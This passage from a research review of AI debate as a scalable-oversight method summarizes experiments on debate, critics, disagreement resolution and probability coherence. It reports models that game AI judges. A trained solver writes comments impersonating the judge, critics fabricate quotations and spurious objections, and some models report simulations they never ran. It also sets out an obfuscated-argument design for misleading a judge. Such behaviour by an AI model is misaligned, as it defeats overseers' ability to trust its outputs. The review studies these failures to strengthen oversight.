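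| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (not significant) |
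| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 points |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (not significant) |

Debate significantly improved accuracy in five of the eight cases, mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions. One of these gains is misleading because the one-sided defense in the baseline had lowered the judge's accuracy. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge gained five points over that baseline, but it did as well when it saw only the solution as it did with the debate.

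Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. On programming problems, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic took part.

A judge doesn't have to be good at the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still gained almost 11 points, whereas gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The gain seems to depend on whether the judge can check a specific objection, such as that a cell in a grid breaks the rule. This is still a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges, because there were so few pairings and the tasks were so different.

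Judges may also trust the critic too much. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is often "rubber stamping".

Rebuttals made almost no difference, so a single critique was about as useful as the full debate. These results support asking for a second opinion more than narrowing a dispute step by step, which the theorems rely on. One reader objected that a critic who may agree isn't really an opponent, and that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The objection seems fair, and Elasky and colleagues replied that they also want to test the adversarial version and train models on both.

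### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a collaborative alternative to debate. Two models answered hard multiple-choice questions independently, and the experiment kept 620 questions on which they disagreed and one of them was right. The models then looked for the crux of their disagreement, meaning the premise or step that caused it. Either model could adopt the other's answer during the discussion, which lasted up to five turns. In the debate condition, each had to defend its first answer throughout.

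One pair of models was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These are the average results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

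The new method beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate was an easy baseline because it did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. The last row gives a harder baseline, the stronger model's score alone, although a judge would need to know which model was stronger to use it. The method beat this baseline only for the GLM and Kimi pair, scoring 67.6% against 64.9% for Kimi alone. For the other pair, it scored 56.5%, well below the 64.4% that Claude scored alone.

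The judge also had few disagreements to settle, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607. Since overall accuracy was only 62%, more than a third of the disputes probably ended with both models agreeing on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They assume that the models are honest and try to reason well. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

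If two systems reported 0.71 and 0.58 and settled their dispute this way, the judge would most likely accept whatever number they agreed on. Finding the crux could still help if the judge then checked it, for example by looking up a disputed entry in a probability table.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Training puts much more pressure on a judge than a single debate does. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns to produce answers that an AI judge rewards, and it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking).

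Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. In the baseline, the model played a role called Alice, which wrote a solution. The judge voted on the solution eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also learned a second role, Bob, which added a short critique before the vote and received the remaining share as its reward. Only a comparison run used the correct answers in training.

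Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they were at the start. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

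Bob exploited the judge too. With no length limit, he won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues capped them at 50 to 150 words. They think judge hacking is the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players. They also tried a weaker judge that had no hidden reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge.

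In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter post on the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they don't mind if Bob lies as long as Alice learns to be right. This makes sense for training but is less reassuring for a dispute between the answers 0.71 and 0.58, which the judge's verdict is supposed to settle.

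A training method can produce better answers while the judge gets worse at recognizing them. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen3-30B model on an easier set of mathematics problems, which the model could mostly solve already. To leave room for improvement, the experiment limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

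### Does the critic have to be trained?

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn during training. In these preliminary runs, Alice did no better than in the baseline, and they concluded that Bob has to train alongside her. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in July 2026 with a method that required fewer resources.

The method, best-of-N, imitates training by generating many answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored them. The 28 questions involved programming, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean.

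On the programming questions, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, another case of reward hacking. Showing the judge a critique fixed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques helped barely more than using ordinary ones. Optimizing both sides therefore did no more for accuracy than optimizing the solver alone, which is the null result on self-play.

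The experiment used only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Best-of-N also applies less pressure than real training, and it can't teach a critic a trick that works on every question. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Kenton and colleagues. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques improved accuracy a lot, while selecting the harshest critique mostly did not. This suggests that the extra critiques may have helped mainly by making a noisy judge more consistent.

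One published example shows that a judge can reach the right verdict after reading an incorrect argument. The problem asks for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. In the smallest disputed case, the walk starts in the middle of three points in a line. The correct answer is 5, but the solution's formula gives 6. One critic miscalculated the answer as 6 and said the formula matched, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critic miscalculated it as 4 and said the formula was wrong. The judge's estimate then dropped to zero, and the second critic won.

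Guan and Hou tried to train models to follow the protocol in which the critic gives probabilities. The debates were about passages several thousand words long, and both debaters started from Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims, so the judge was stronger than the debaters. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on whether each subclaim was correct, which should have been easier than learning from wins and losses.

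The smallest model barely learned during its run. Its estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its prover hardly changed from its untrained state. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's outputs stayed close to 0.5.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can learn. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The eight-billion-parameter run completed 120 rounds of training in four days, and an experiment whose prover can't write a coherent subclaim can't test a theorem about stable arguments. A fairer test would start with models that can already split a claim into sensible subclaims.

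### Would an obfuscated argument have shown up?

All of these tasks have known answers, so if a solver had won with an obfuscated argument, the results would have counted it as a wrong verdict. But a wrong verdict can also mean that the critic missed an easy mistake or that the judge ignored a good objection. To identify obfuscation, an experiment would have to show that the critic knew the answer was wrong but lost because it couldn't locate the false step. None of these experiments showed this. In the human physics debates of 2020, by contrast, people built obfuscated arguments on purpose.

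Kenton and colleagues came closest, in a side experiment in which they gave Bob the correct answers during training. He learned to say accurately whether Alice was right when that was his task, but improved only slowly when his task was to convince the judge of the truth. Obfuscated arguments would produce this gap, but so would a judge that was erratic or hard to persuade, which is the explanation they prefer. Asking Bob to point to the first false line and comparing his choice with an expert's would help distinguish the two explanations.

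Another example from Arcadia Alignment looks a lot like the problem Barnes and Christiano described. A program was wrong, but even the strongest critique did not include an input that broke it. The critic argued that the program's search method could skip the best option and worked through two inputs, but concluded that the program handled both correctly. It then asserted that some larger case would fail. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can say little more than this. But the instructions forbade the critic to concede, so it would probably have said much the same about a correct program.

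Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their format, meaning that their debates don't have the structure the theory assumes. Their positive results are therefore no evidence that debate can cope with such arguments. A critic of a program or a grid puzzle needs only one failing input or one wrong cell, and the judge can check it immediately. The experiment on disagreement resolution couldn't have detected obfuscation because nobody was trying to expose a false answer once the models had agreed on it. Guan and Hou say that they had no measure of obfuscation, and their debates were too shallow for it to matter much.

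### Are the models' probabilities coherent?

None of these experiments had debaters dispute a posterior probability. For such a debate to make sense, a probability that a model gives, such as 0.71, has to be meaningful, and the model's other probabilities should be consistent with it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' probabilities were consistent by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, it should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half of the 30 test scenarios allowed such bets for almost every model and rule of probability. When the questions came in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5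 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

This complicates methods such as amplification, which compare answers from separate copies of a model. Copies of a perfectly honest system might often contradict each other, so a contradiction would not be good evidence of a lie.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models update on evidence by comparing how far they shifted their odds with the shift Bayes' rule required, given the models' own probabilities for the evidence. Larger models did better, but every model shifted too little. In the main comparison, the best model multiplied its odds by only about 3 on average when the evidence should have multiplied them by 10. The paper tested only models with up to about 14 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions or reason.

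A Bayesian should also be unable to predict which way their next update will go. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a 2024 study found that language models violate this condition in simple experiments with artificial data. Such a model would fail Aaronson's test for conversations between Bayesians even if it were not deceptive.

Newer models do much better if they can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, an invented science in which a model identifies which of eight kinds of protein it has been given from up to six noisy measurements and all the probabilities it needs. Models that answered without reasoning were far from the exact posterior after only a few measurements, while models that reasoned first came very close to it. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

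In a harder version, no simple formula gives the posterior. Models with reasoning but no tools set the problem up correctly and determined that it required a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a real simulation, and its answers were close to the reference posterior. Doubly-efficient debate is well suited to catching fabricated simulations because the debater would have to write out every step.

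Filbry and colleagues call these harder posteriors intractable in a weaker sense than the one used in the hardness theorems, since ordinary sampling can estimate them well. The results suggest that capable models with code will rarely disagree much about easy networks, and that the disputes left for a judge will tend to come from networks where sampling fails.

### A test with known posteriors

A better experiment would use networks that the experimenter can solve exactly but the debaters can't. Formulas with 24 coins would be a good start, because a computer can check all of their roughly 16.8 million possible throws in seconds. The debaters could use a tool to test only 500 throws, and couldn't run their own code. The judge would be a weaker model that could test perhaps 20.

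In the first part, about one throw in 20 would satisfy the formula, so each debater would keep about 25 throws. If the exact posterior were 0.75, each estimate would typically be off by about 0.09. More than a quarter of the time, two honest debaters' estimates would differ by 0.13 or more, as 0.71 and 0.58 do. The judge would have to say which estimate was closer to the exact posterior. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. With 400 disputes, the judge's accuracy could be measured to within about five percentage points.

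The most important baseline would be to skip the debate and use the same computing time to draw more samples. If this gives a better estimate, there is no reason to hold a debate about that network. Other baselines would be the plain average of the two estimates and a judge who sees only those two numbers.

The second part would test obfuscation, using formulas that very few throws satisfy. Suppose one formula has 128 satisfying throws, half of them with y heads. Alice lists all 64 throws with y heads but leaves out 18 with y tails. Her list implies a posterior of 64/110, or about 0.58, but the correct posterior is 0.5. Every throw on her list passes the judge's test. The experimenter tells Bob the correct posterior but not which throws are missing. If he tests 500 throws at random, his chance of finding a missing one is about 1 in 1,900.

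For comparison, a second formula would have 64 satisfying throws with y heads and 46 with y tails. Alice's list would then be complete, and Bob would have to argue that it wasn't. The two lists look alike, and in both debates Bob says that throws are missing. A useful protocol would make the judge accept the complete list more often than the incomplete one. A protocol that only made the judge more suspicious would lower acceptance of both lists.

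The experimenter could then increase Bob's searching power until the judge began to tell the two cases apart. This would measure how much computing power an honest debater needs, which the theorems usually only bound. The experimenter would also need to check that the debaters can't solve the formula by reasoning. If they can, the experimenter can add coins, since even 30 coins have only about a billion possible outcomes.

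Random formulas might be unlike the networks people care about. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses eighty real-world belief networks from the literature, and those small enough to solve exactly could provide more realistic test cases. Giving the variables invented names, as in ProteinWorld, would stop models from relying on memorized facts about the subject. Repeating the test at 16, 20, 24 and 28 coins with the same budgets would show whether the benefit of debate persists as the debaters see a smaller share of the possible throws.
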